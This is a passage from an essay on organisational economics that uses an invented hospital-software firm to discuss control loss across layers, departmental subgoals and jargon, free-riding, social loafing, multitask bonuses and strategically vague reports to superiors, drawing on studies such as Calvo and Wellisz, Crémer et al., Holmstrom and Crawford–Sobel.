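Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, challenged Williamson's conclusion by showing that layers limit the size of a firm only under certain kinds of supervision. In their model, control loss means shirking. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, and the less time each subordinate gets, the less likely the firm is to find out how much of the week she worked. If it finds out, it pays her only for those hours. Otherwise it pays her for the whole week.

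An owner who supervises everyone herself soon reaches a limit, because the more people she hires, the less she watches each of them and the less they work. So she hires supervisors, and supervisors for the supervisors. If everyone at every layer gets the same wage and the same amount of a superior's time as the front line did in the small firm, everyone has the same reason to work. Shirking is then the same in every layer and does not accumulate from one layer to the next. If the original small firm was profitable enough, each new layer adds to profit, and the firm can grow without limit.

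The argument fails if employees know when their supervisor is watching, because they then work only at those times. To get two people to work half the week each, a supervisor must spend a full week watching them and must be watched for just as long, so adding supervisors saves the owner no time. With 4,096 front-line staff working half the week, she would need 2,048 weeks of her own time every week. Unannounced checks are enough to make unlimited growth possible again, because a supervisor who might look in at any moment can keep several people at work.

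Economists disagree about how much this proves. Mookherjee reports that the result holds in several more realistic versions, including one in which the firm judges supervisors by their subordinates' output. In 1994, Yingyi Qian reintroduced a limit on growth by multiplying the firm's revenue by the effort of every supervisor in the chain, but Mookherjee objects that Qian did not explain why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on her subordinates. Goubko and Mishin even read Qian's paper as showing that control loss cannot limit growth. In *Organizational diseconomies of scale* (1990), McAfee and McMillan derived a limit from the costs of operating a hierarchy.

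For shared intent, the more important point is that Calvo and Wellisz were writing about effort. In their model, everyone knows what the work is, supervisors report honestly, and only the number of hours people work is in question. A supervisor can catch a developer who goes home at noon, but if she has misunderstood the founder, she will be pleased with a developer who spends the whole week on the wrong feature. Closer supervision would only get that feature finished sooner. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make the same complaint about this literature, that control requires directing people as well as making them work. Calvo and Wellisz did show that losses need not accumulate across layers if something at each layer restores the standard. Surprise inspections can do that for effort, but restoring meaning takes someone who knows what the founder meant.

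### Questions that get worse

Williamson's fraction stays the same over time. In a real firm it may drift, because a manager has to know something about the work below her to ask useful questions about it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated this on a computer with one superior and one honest, obedient subordinate. The superior starts with perfect information. She gives orders and asks for a report. The subordinate slightly misunderstands her, and she slightly misunderstands his answer. She then bases her next orders and questions on what she now believes.

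In eight of ten simulation runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 rounds of decisions. In the other two, it stayed high for 100 rounds but collapsed when the simulation ran longer. The researchers concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a completely stable environment. They argued that this happens even without a formal hierarchy, because colleagues who keep one another informed also misunderstand one another.

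That conclusion is much stronger than the simulation can support. In an earlier version, the quality of the subordinate's answers was simply proportional to the quality of the questions, and there was no collapse. The researchers found this unrealistic, so they raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2, which makes poor questions produce disproportionately poor answers. They justified the change with Bartlett's finding that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, but the figure of 1.2 did not come from an experiment. Even with no further misunderstanding, this change reduces information that is 95 per cent right to 73 per cent after ten exchanges and 14 per cent after twenty.

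The superior also receives very little information without asking the right question. This information includes routine accounts and anything the subordinate thinks she should know. The program printed in the paper sets it at 0.003, on a scale where 1 is everything she needs. The researchers say that adding other sources would not affect the pattern of results, but their equations suggest otherwise. If she received 0.1 this way and each message lost at most 2 per cent, the program's maximum, her information would recover no matter how low it had fallen. A founder who sees the outage log and talks to a few customers might well receive that much.

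### Routes around the layers

The obvious remedy is to send messages by more than one route. Suppose the founder's reason for a decision has a 66 per cent chance of reaching an engineer through her managers, and the same chance of reaching her through a separate chain, such as a network of safety officers. If the two chains fail independently, the chance that at least one delivers it is 88 per cent. If they deliver different versions, the engineer can tell that something has gone wrong and ask which is right. The gain would be smaller if both chains tended to drop the same things, as they probably would with caveats.

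*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used simulations based on Williamson's model to compare ways of limiting control loss in hierarchies with three to 11 levels, including a second hierarchy alongside the first, mentoring, and closer ties between managers and their direct subordinates. The paper recommends second hierarchies for small organisations and those with high turnover, and mentoring for large ones with low turnover. Where units depend on one another's work, it recommends uniformly high control across the organisation. These recommendations are based on simulation results rather than observations of firms that tried the arrangements.

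The founder could also skip some layers. Half an hour with each of the 64 managers would take her 32 hours and leave only three steps to the front line. At 90 per cent per step, that would raise the share that arrives from 66 to 73 per cent. Meeting all 512 team leaders instead would raise it to 81 per cent but take 256 hours. Either way, she would have to tell the directors what she had said, or they would go on giving instructions without knowing about hers.

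## How departments come to pursue different goals

Suppose the founder's message gets through every layer intact, so that all 4,681 people can repeat that reliability comes first and explain why. Departments may still work against each other, because nobody can work on a goal this broad until someone divides it up. The founder asks the sales department to keep hospitals as customers, since a firm that loses its customers cannot keep anybody's rota running. She asks the engineers to prevent outages. Each department now has a subgoal, a part of the overall goal that is worth pursuing only because it contributes to the rest.

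Then the largest customer, a hospital, asks for its shift-swapping feature by the end of the month. The sales department sees that the hospital is about to leave, while the engineers are worried about an imminent outage. Both concerns are justified, and both departments believe they are serving the firm. They could have this disagreement even if the founder paid everyone the same salary.

### From part of the goal to the whole of it

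In *Organizations*, March and Simon explained the drift from an organisation's goals to its departments' subgoals largely by what people pay attention to. In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe the division of labour as one way organisations direct attention, since people attend to the tasks they are given. A database engineer who hears about customers for half an hour of each 40-hour week spends 24 hours on customers over a 48-week year and about 1,900 on her own department's work.

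With experience, people in different departments also learn to notice warning signs that the others would miss. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) reviewed research on what executives notice and reported that people become more sensitive to subtle changes in a field as they get to know it. An engineer learns to spot a query that runs slightly slower than it did last week, while a salesman of the same seniority learns to worry when a customer's purchasing manager stops returning his calls.

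Even when people notice something outside their own task, they may not report it. On the morning of the Challenger disaster in 1986, a crew inspecting ice on the space shuttle and its launch pad noticed very low temperatures on the solid rocket boosters, where investigators later found the fault that destroyed the shuttle. The crew did not report the temperatures because they had nothing to do with its assignment.

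Each department also gets different feedback. The sales department hears within days that it has lost a hospital, but it never hears about the outages that the engineers prevented. The engineers know at once when the system goes down, but if a hospital leaves because new features came too late, they learn of it only from another department's report, if at all. So each department keeps learning that its own subgoal matters. Starbuck and Milliken describe a case where such feedback was misleading. Top managers at Facit, which made mechanical calculators, told their salesmen to ask customers about electronic ones. The salesmen kept reporting that Facit's customers almost unanimously preferred mechanical calculators, even as the number of customers plummeted. These reports may well have been accurate, since anyone who preferred an electronic calculator had probably stopped being a customer.

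March and Simon also pointed out that people talk mostly to others in their own unit, who hear the same news and confirm the same conclusions. Eventually someone may pursue the subgoal when it no longer serves the goal, as when an engineer blocks the urgent security patch. She might be able to give the founder's reason if asked, but it doesn't occur to her when she decides.

### Twenty-three executives and a steel company

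DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon looked for this effect in 1958. They gave 23 executives from one large manufacturing company the same business case about a steel firm, and asked each to name the firm's most important problem, the one a new president should deal with first. The wording encouraged them to think like the head of the whole company, but five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives named a problem with the way the firm was organised.

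The study is well known but small. If department made no difference to which ten of the 23 people named sales, at least five of the six sales executives would still be among those ten about 3 per cent of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The sales executives may also have seen a sales problem because they knew more about sales than the others did, or because they were already interested in sales when they went into it.

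Later researchers disagreed about the effect. Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and selective perception*, recorded managers' entire work histories, measured their beliefs and examined how they handled information about an ill-defined business decision. The managers were less narrow than people had come to expect. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found in a field study that the areas in which top executives had worked did not affect which changes they perceived in their organisations' environments.

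Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated both the 1958 study and Walsh's, and traced the conflicting results to differences in procedure. Managers perceived more broadly when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems, whereas Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one. The links they found between experience and perception were mostly negative, so experience may lead managers to overlook things more than it helps them notice things.

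Salespeople can therefore see more than sales problems. A manager's department probably affects which problems she mentions first more than which ones she could list if asked. This still matters in a busy firm, where people often act on the first thing that comes to mind. A simple remedy may be for the founder to ask her sales director for the five biggest risks in a release instead of the biggest one.

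Waller and colleagues' result also weakens March and Simon's explanation less than it seems to. They studied how past experience affects people at the top, who have reason to think about the whole organisation. The database engineer, by contrast, focuses on the database because she is working on it now.

### Words for common cases

Departments also develop their own vocabularies, often for good reason. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, modelled the benefits and drawbacks of a specialised language. In their model, a salesman describes each customer's problem to an engineer who can solve it. Neither can learn more than K words, so one word may have to cover several possible problems. A code assigns each possible problem to one of those words.

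When the engineer hears word k, she knows that the customer has one of the n_k problems it covers, and she has to work out which. This costs her d(n_k), which is higher for a broader word. If the salesman uses word k with probability p_k, the expected cost of diagnosis is

D = p₁d(n₁) + p₂d(n₂) + … + p_K·d(n_K).

The best code has narrow words for frequent problems and broad words for rare ones. Two departments whose frequent problems differ will therefore do best with different codes.

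As an invented example, suppose the hospital firm also sells to care homes and has a separate department for them. Each department has one salesperson, one engineer and half the customers. Customers report three kinds of fault, in these proportions:

| Department | Rota | Login | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Care homes | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Each person can learn only two words for faults, and diagnosis takes an hour for each fault a word could mean. The hospital department does best with one word for rota faults and another for everything else. Its engineer spends one hour on 80 per cent of cases and two hours on the rest, an average of 1.2 hours. The care-home department gets the same average with one word for payroll faults and another for everything else. But these codes don't work between departments, because "everything else" means login or payroll faults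 to the hospital engineer and rota or login faults to the care-home salesman.

If both departments adopt the hospital code, they can understand each other. The hospital engineer still needs 1.2 hours per case, but the care-home engineer now needs 1.9, because most of her cases have become "everything else". The average for the two departments rises to 1.55 hours, which is the lowest any shared two-word code can achieve. In this example, the common language is one department's own language, and only the other department loses time by adopting it.

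It may still be worth having if the departments can help each other. Suppose, following an example from Crémer and colleagues, that each department has one engineer, who can handle one customer a day. Each department gets no customers on a quarter of days, one on half and two on a quarter. Working separately, the two departments handle an average of 1.5 customers a day between them. If an idle engineer can take the other department's extra customer, the average rises to 1.625.

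The departments could also keep their own codes and have a manager who knows both translate when a customer goes to the other department's engineer. Diagnosis then takes 1.25 hours on average, because one customer in 13 does this and probably has a fault that is unusual there. If each customer brings in $1,000 and the manager's translating costs $50 a day, the daily profit before other costs is as follows.

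| Cost of an hour's diagnosis | Separate codes | Common code | Separate codes and a translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,320 | $1,373 | $1,371 |
| $300 | $960 | $869 | $964 |
| $500 | $600 | $366 | $556 |

A common code is best when vague words do little harm, a translator is best when they do moderate harm, and separate codes without a translator are best when they do a lot of harm. Crémer and colleagues prove that this order holds more generally, provided the translator is not too expensive. They also show that a common code becomes more attractive if the departments gain more from cooperating or if their customers have more similar problems.

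Their model rules out a compromise in which departments share some words and keep others to themselves, because every additional private word uses up part of the engineer's limited vocabulary. They call this result "too strong". If learning more words were difficult instead of impossible, an engineer might well learn some. They also leave out incentives, so nobody in the model uses jargon to hide anything.

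In the model, a vague word only delays the engineer, who always finds the fault eventually. Real departments can use the same word without knowing that they mean different things by it. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq, killing everyone on board. Drawing on Scott Snook's book about the incident, Crémer and colleagues report that Air Force pilots took the word "aircraft" to include helicopters and Army pilots did not. The Air Force pilots therefore did not expect any American helicopters there, while the Army pilots did not think they were breaking the rules. The two services also understood "area of responsibility" in opposite ways. A translator could have helped, but people look for one only when they know that they don't understand each other.

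In 2002 and 2003, the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, adopted common terms from statistical process control for its scientists and engineers. It also reorganised its large projects around groups from several disciplines. The institute's director of sequencing operations, who was not a neutral observer, told Crémer and colleagues in an interview that coordination improved and managers spent less time on it. Because the institute introduced the terms and the groups together, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the terms.

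### Not knowing, not understanding and not agreeing

Research on product development inside firms has found that the trouble between departments is often about more than words, in which case a common vocabulary doesn't help. Dougherty (1992), in *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms*, found that departments had separate "thought worlds", which kept innovators from combining their knowledge of technology with their knowledge of the market. The firms' usual product development routines made it even harder for departments to learn from one another. Successful innovators overcame both barriers.

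For *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries*, Paul Carlile (2002) observed four departments that depended on one another to develop and make a high-volume product. He described the knowledge in each department as "localized, embedded, and invested". People learn about the problems their own department faces, and much of what they know is embedded in how they work. They have also invested effort in acquiring it, so an engineer who accepts a new method may lose the benefit of years spent mastering the old one.

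Carlile's *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) distinguishes three kinds of boundary between specialists, and the rushed feature could run into any of them. At a syntactic boundary, people only need to transfer information. For example, the support desk knows that the customer wants shift-swapping on just two wards, but the sales department doesn't, and a phone call is enough to fix this.

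At a semantic boundary, people receive the same information but interpret it differently, so someone has to translate. When the engineers warn the sales director of a possible outage, he imagines a website going down for ten minutes, while they mean that nurses will arrive tomorrow morning and nobody will know which ward they belong on.

At a pragmatic boundary, people understand each other but still disagree about what to do. Suppose both departments accept that the feature has a 5 per cent chance of causing an outage, and that the customer's contract is worth $200,000. The salespeople, who have calmed many angry customers, think an outage would cost the firm $2 million in lost business. They put the expected loss at $100,000, so they want to release the feature. The engineers, who have rebuilt rotas by hand after an outage, think it would cost $6 million. They put the expected loss at $300,000,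 so they want to wait.

Everyone in this dispute knows the founder's rule, and nobody puts her own interests first, but the rule doesn't specify how much risk a contract is worth. More explanation may narrow the gap between $2 million and $6 million, but nobody knows the true figure. According to Wlazlak, in *Integration Across Knowledge Boundaries During New Product Introduction*, people crossing a pragmatic boundary have to negotiate over interests as well as translate, change some of what they know, and create something new. The trial on two wards was one such solution, since the salesman had to give up his idea that the customer needed the whole feature, and the engineers had to set up a separate copy of the system.

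Innovators may fail even after crossing all of these boundaries. *Sustained product innovation in large, mature organizations* (Dougherty and Hardy, 1996) examined 15 firms that averaged 54,000 employees and 96 years of age. Innovators there lacked the power to connect their new products with the firm's resources, processes and strategy. For example, an engineer and a salesman may agree on a trial but still need somebody to give them a server.

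These studies are better evidence of how such boundaries work than of how they depend on size. The firms Dougherty and Hardy studied were all very large and mostly very old, so their problems may have come from age as much as from size. A firm of 80 people with separate sales and engineering departments could have the same quarrel over the rushed feature.

### When departments ought to differ

It could be a mistake for the founder to try to get her departments to think alike, according to research that Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch published in 1967. They studied sales, production and research departments at ten firms that made plastics, packaged foods or containers. They measured how formal each department's structure was, whether its managers cared more about the task or about getting on with colleagues, how far ahead they looked, and whether they were most concerned with customers, costs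 or science. They called the extent of the differences between departments "differentiation". They used "integration" to mean how well departments collaborated when their work required it, and asked managers to rate this.

In plastics, where products and technology were changing quickly, the most successful firms had departments that differed a great deal and still collaborated well. Less successful firms fell short on one or the other. Such differences generally make collaboration harder, as when a researcher thinks in years and a sales manager thinks in weeks. The container business was more stable, and a firm could do well there with departments that were more alike. Lawrence and Lorsch concluded that departments should differ more when a firm's environment is more varied, and should be more closely integrated when they depend more on one another.

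Lawrence and Lorsch studied only ten firms, and they relied on managers' perceptions to measure both departments and environments. In 1973, Henry Tosi, Ramon Aldag and Ronald Storey compared answers to Lawrence and Lorsch's questions about environmental uncertainty with the actual volatility of 22 firms' finances and industries. The correlations ranged from −0.29 to +0.07, so the questions may not have measured uncertainty at all. This casts more doubt on the advice about matching a firm to its environment than on the finding that very different departments can work well together. But good results may also have led managers to rate their colleagues more kindly, which would explain some of the apparent integration at successful firms.

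Starbuck and Milliken likewise thought that people can work together very effectively while describing their common situation quite differently, because people with different backgrounds may each see a different part of it accurately. The firm needs someone to notice the slow query and someone to notice the unanswered calls. If the founder trained her salespeople to worry about outages as much as the engineers do, she would have fewer arguments about releases, but she might lose more hospitals without warning.

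Departments may not have to settle which of their goals matters more. As Jonaityte and Warglien explain, Richard Cyert and James March argued in 1963 that organisations often deal with conflicting goals by attending to them one after another. A factory under pressure to keep production smooth and satisfy customers might focus on production for a while and then on customers. The hospital firm could similarly spend three weeks of each month on new features and the fourth on testing. This works as long as each goal can be postponed. But when the largest customer wants its feature finished during testing week, somebody has to decide which goal to put first.

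## When people understand the goal but gain from something else

Suppose the founder settles the argument by putting testing before the customer's feature this month, and everyone knows what she wants and why. Some people, like the release manager whose bonus depends on the renewal, may still do something else because it pays them better.

### One share in 4,681

Suppose the staff own the hospital firm and share its profits equally. An engineer could spend a few evenings tidying up the shared database. She values the effort at $100, and the work would earn the firm $1,200. In the firm of eight, her share of the gain is $150, so she comes out $50 ahead. In the firm of 4,681, her share is about 26 cents, so she loses $99.74. If all 4,681 people did one such job, each would be $1,100 better off, but each would do better still by leaving the work to the others, which economists call free-riding.

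Even the firm of eight loses some good work this way. A job that costs the person doing it $100 and earns the firm $700 returns only $87.50 to that person. With equal shares, the person gains only if the job earns the firm more than eight times what it costs them, or more than 4,681 times in the large firm.

Unequal shares do not remove the problem. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which people can see only the total output. If the members divide all of it among themselves, no sharing rule will get two or more of them to put in the efficient amount of effort. Border (2004) explains the proof in lecture notes titled *Moral hazard in teams*. Effort is efficient when each person works until another hour would add only as much output as that hour is worth to them, say $100. To stop a member from skipping the last hour, the rule must cut her pay by at least $100 when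 output falls by $100. But nobody knows who skipped it, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by that much. In the firm of eight, the cuts would total at least $800 when output had fallen by only $100, so the members would no longer be dividing all of it.

Holmstrom's solution was an owner who keeps the money if the team misses its target. Suppose she pays each person $150 if all 4,681 jobs get done and nothing otherwise. Skipping a job then saves $100 and loses $150, however large the firm is. But an engineer who expects even one colleague to fail has no reason to work. Bad luck would also ruin the scheme in a large firm. If each job has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, a team of eight will complete every job 99 per cent of the time, but a firm of 4,681 will do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

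Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work if the members dislike risk. But their dislike of risk can also help a team manage without an owner. Rasmusen described a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when output is low, though few people seem likely to sign one.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Colleagues usually work together for years, so someone who free-rides now can lose by it later. Suppose everyone does one $1,200 job a month, and all of them stop for good as soon as anyone skips hers. An engineer in the large firm who skips a job saves $99.74 this month and loses $1,100 in every later month. Repeated dealings can therefore prevent free-riding in a firm of any size, but only if the others notice a skipped job and stop working in response. In the large firm, one skipped job costs each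 of them 26 cents, which they could never distinguish from an ordinary bad month, and 4,680 people are unlikely to stop working over it anyway. In the firm of eight, a colleague would notice that the database was still slow and ask her why.

In the large firm, the engineer's teammates can also see what she does. But the nine members of the team together receive only $2.31 of the $1,200, so they have little financial reason to press her. They may even prefer that nobody makes the others look bad. Peer pressure helps the firm only if the team has another reason to care, for instance because one of them will have to do the job she neglects.

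Pride in one's work does not depend on the size of the firm. If an engineer would pay $100 or more to avoid the embarrassment of a messy database, she will tidy it up whether she has seven colleagues or 4,680. Attachment to a group seems to have a more modest effect. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, a meta-analysis, found a small but statistically highly significant link between how cohesive a group is and how well it performs.

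A manager who monitors the work and sees that the engineer did the job can pay her $150 for it, however many colleagues she has. Most employees earn wages rather than equal shares of a profit, so the arithmetic applies mainly to work that managers cannot see or cannot credit to one person. Large firms may well have more of that work, but the $1,200 example does not show how much.

### Pulling a rope in company

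Groups can produce less than their members could separately because people try less hard or get in one another's way. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) used rope-pulling to separate these causes in *The Ringelmann Effect*. They knew of an earlier study by Ringelmann from a brief summary published in 1927, which reported that people pulled at 93 per cent of their individual strength in pairs, 85 per cent in threes and 49 per cent in groups of eight.

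In their first experiment, 102 male students pulled alone and in groups of up to six. In their second, 36 men wore blindfolds and always pulled alone, but sometimes believed that others were pulling behind them. The researchers' helpers swayed the rope and made sounds of exertion, but did not pull. Because nobody else was pulling, any loss had to come from reduced effort, not poor coordination.

| Group size | Pull per person in real groups | Pull by one person who believed in partners |
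|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 82% | 85% |
| 6 | 78% | 86% |

Most of the loss came from reduced effort. In groups of six, this could account for about 14 of the 22 percentage points, although Ingham and colleagues warned against comparing the two experiments too strictly. The men's effort stopped falling once they believed they had two partners. If they had been working out their share of the credit, they should have pulled less hard in a group of six than in a group of three.

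Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, pointed out a weakness in the second experiment: anyone who was not pulling stood and watched, so a man who pulled alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder to impress it. They tested clapping and shouting instead, and found that people in groups of two, four and six each produced 71, 51 and 40 per cent of what they could produce alone. Some of that loss came from sound waves cancelling one another and from people shouting at slightly different moments. In a further experiment, participants wore blindfolds and headphones, and the audience stayed the same size. People still made less effort in groups, in addition to the loss from poor coordination. The researchers called this reduced effort social loafing.

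Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social loafing a meta-analytic review and theoretical integration*, analysed 78 studies and found loafing across many tasks and populations. They described the effect as moderate, according to Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*. The Decision Lab's *Social Loafing* reports that it was greater among men, in Western countries and on simple tasks. The male American students in Ingham and colleagues' rope-pulling study were therefore a rather favourable case for finding it. They were also strangers who never learned their scores, and Ingham and colleagues wondered whether members of an established team would also loaf.

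Loafing may spread, however. In an experiment that Simply Psychology describes, people who thought their partner was capable but lazy sharply reduced their own effort, even when the task needed their effort. An engineer who believes other departments are loafing may likewise do less, even if she is wrong.

### A bonus for 35,000 people

Martin Weitzman and Douglas Kruse reviewed the research in 1990 and found that firms with profit sharing tended to be more productive. If only money mattered, sharing profits among thousands of people should have almost no effect. But the finding is weak evidence that profit sharing raised productivity, since prosperous and well-run firms may be more likely to introduce it.

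A bonus scheme at the American airline Continental provides a better test. In 1995, Continental promised each of its roughly 35,000 hourly employees $65 for every month it ranked among the industry's top five for punctuality. Even if a baggage handler's extra effort raised the chance of reaching the top five by one in 10,000, it would earn her less than a cent a month on average. But Marc Knez and Duncan Simester found in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (2001) that the scheme improved performance. Punctuality improved more at airports where Continental's own staff handled the flights than at those where it used outside contractors, who did not get the bonus.

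Knez and Simester gave much of the credit to the airline's small work groups, whose members could see who was holding up a flight. That explains how colleagues could put pressure on one another, but not quite why they did, since each also had less than a cent at stake. Perhaps a monthly target that everyone knew about made it easier to complain about a slow colleague. The 1/n argument predicted less effort than the employees made. It may be more accurate for ordinary profit sharing, because a baggage handler can see what delays a flight but has little idea how her work affects annual profits.

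### Paying for features

Suppose the hospital firm pays its engineers for individual results. It can count the features an engineer releases but not the outages she prevents. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a bonus for features could then be worse than no bonus. In their model, an employee divides limited attention among several tasks. Up to a point she does not mind working, so on a fixed salary she will work a normal week and divide her time as the firm asks. A bonus for one task draws her attention away from the others.

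In an invented example, an engineer works 40 hours a week and completes one feature, worth $2,000 to the firm, for every ten hours she spends on features. She spends the rest of her time testing, which reduces the chance that she will cause an outage costing $2.5 million. The firm considers paying her a bonus of $200 per feature.

| Hours on features | Hours on testing | Value of features | Weekly chance of outage | Expected cost of outage | Gain to firm before bonus | Her bonus |
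|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | $8,000 | 0.40% | $10,000 | −$2,000 | $800 |
| 30 | 10 | $6,000 | 0.16% | $4,000 | $2,000 | $600 |
| 20 | 20 | $4,000 | 0.04% | $1,000 | $3,000 | $400 |
| 10 | 30 | $2,000 | 0.02% | $500 | $1,500 | $200 |

On a fixed salary, the engineer is willing to divide her week equally between features and testing, which is best for the firm. With the bonus, she earns most by not testing at all. The firm then loses $2,800 a week, including the bonus. If the bonus motivates her to work 50 hours, all on features, the firm still loses $1,000.

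The firm could fine her for outages, but these are so rare that an engineer who never tests has a better than 80 per cent chance of having none in a year. To make her choose 20 hours of testing, the fine would have to exceed about $167,000. Even if she did exactly what the founder wanted, she would still have a roughly 2 per cent chance each year of having to pay it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus makes the trade-off explicit. If the employee does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, and risk does not bother her, it reduces to

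α = B₁ − kB₂.

Here α is the bonus for an extra hour of measured work, B₁ and B₂ are the values to the firm of an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work, and k is the number of unmeasured hours she gives up for each extra measured one. If an hour on features is worth $200, an hour of testing is worth $300 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is $50. If k is 0.8, the best bonus is −$40, so the firm should discourage work on features even though it wants features. But if the two tasks help each other, k is negative and the bonus should exceed $200. The argument against bonuses therefore depends on tasks competing for the same attention.

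Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the theory could explain why firms use incentive pay less than simpler models predict. In fast food, for example, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while the managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee owns the business and loses money if she lets it run down, but a manager on commission might neglect the restaurant to raise this year's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warned that paying for individual output may be "especially dysfunctional in large hierarchies", where people may neglect joint work because nobody can tell who contributed what.

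One remedy they proposed was to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. The firm could hire feature developers on a bonus and testers on a salary. It would then have two groups with different subgoals, and someone would have to get them to work together.

### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

Firms often fail to notice what they are rewarding. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) describes an insurance company that judged how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because patients complained when they were underpaid but usually kept quiet when they were overpaid.

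The same company gave outstanding employees a 5 per cent rise, most others 4 per cent and grossly negligent ones 3 per cent. At most two employees in each section could be rated outstanding. Anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole of a 4 or 5 per cent rise. Repeated lateness could therefore lose an employee four percentage points, while excellent work could gain her only one. Kerr observed that the company got attendance rather than the performance it hoped for.

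He also cited a Florida county that paid psychiatrists $325 for judging someone incapable of managing their own affairs and $125 for judging them capable. Of 598 such cases in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. But Kerr did not say how many of the 598 people really were incapable, or compare the county with one that paid the same fee for either finding. His cases are better evidence that people can have a reason to do the wrong thing than of how much difference that reason made.

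Kerr also suspected that some managers get exactly what they want, whatever they claim. If the founder talks about reliability but promotes whoever ships the most features, her engineers may conclude that she really wants features, and they may be right. Their behaviour would then match her actual intent but not her stated one.

Kerr advised making the formal reward system encourage the behaviour the organisation wants. For the hospital firm, this advice could be bad if it led to a larger bonus for whichever part of reliability was easiest to count. *On the folly of hoping for A (2008)* criticises the later literature for reducing Kerr's reward systems to incentive pay, and for treating measurement and reward as enough to produce the behaviour a firm wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a reason to expect that measurement and reward are not enough.

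### Reports from people who want something

Some information gets lost by accident, but differing interests also affect what people tell their superiors. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a version in which reports cost nothing and the receiver cannot commit in advance to how she will respond.

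Suppose a team leader knows how long the firm should delay a release to make it safe. The right delay is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 100 days. The director wants exactly that delay. The team leader wants his release bonus, so he would prefer a delay ten days shorter.

The leader cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the director believed his figures, he would report 40 days when the release needed 50. She would expect this and add ten, so he would subtract more. Only a vague report can be credible, such as "a short delay" if the release needs less than 70 days and "a long delay" if it needs more. The director then allows the average for each report, 35 days or 85. A leader whose release needs exactly 70 days would like 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so he has no reason to move the cut-off.

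If b is the number of days by which he wants to shorten the delay, the cut-offs between reports follow the rule

xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ − 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b days narrower than the one below it, and soon there is no room for another.

| Days by which he wants a shorter delay | Most reports he can distinguish | Delays covered by the mildest report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 to 26 days |
| 5 | 3 | 0 to 53 days |
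| 10 | 2 | 0 to 70 days |
| 25 or more | 1 | 0 to 100 days |

The director hears clearly about the worst problems, but moderately bad news sounds the same as good news, so a release that needs a 65-day delay gets 35 days. She is not systematically deceived, because she knows what the leader wants and allows for it. The average delay is still 50 days, so his vagueness doesn't shorten delays overall. If the firm changed his bonus so that he wanted to save one day instead of ten, he could give seven distinct reports instead of two. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that stable sets of vague reports like these exist, but confirmed the result.

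The director could do better if she could check the facts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this kind of cheap talk from situations in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If the leader does not show his test results, the director can guess that they are bad, but only if she knows he has them. In a firm of eight she would probably have heard the tests running, whereas the founder of the large firm has 512 team leaders and does not know which tests each of them ran.

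The director could also ask two people who know the same facts. Wolitzky explains that both may tell the truth if she can respond to any disagreement with a decision they would both hate, such as cancelling the release. He adds that this is not necessarily realistic. If she cancelled a release after every disagreement, her informants would soon start agreeing on their answers beforehand.

People seem to hold back bad news even when they have little to gain from it. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported in 1970 that students were more reluctant to give a stranger bad news than good news, even though they had not caused it. In firms, ambition seems to strengthen this tendency. William Read's *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962) compared what managers considered their most difficult problems with what their superiors believed those problems were. The more a manager wanted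 promotion, the less the two tended to agree, particularly if he did not trust his superior. Ambitious managers may also differ from others in other ways, so this correlation does not prove that they were hiding their problems.

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. Many feared that others would think badly of them if they spoke up. The study does not establish that people in large firms are more reluctant to speak up than people in small ones, but in a large firm a warning from the front line has to get past several managers, each with a reputation to protect.

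## How newcomers and fast growth unsettle shared expectations

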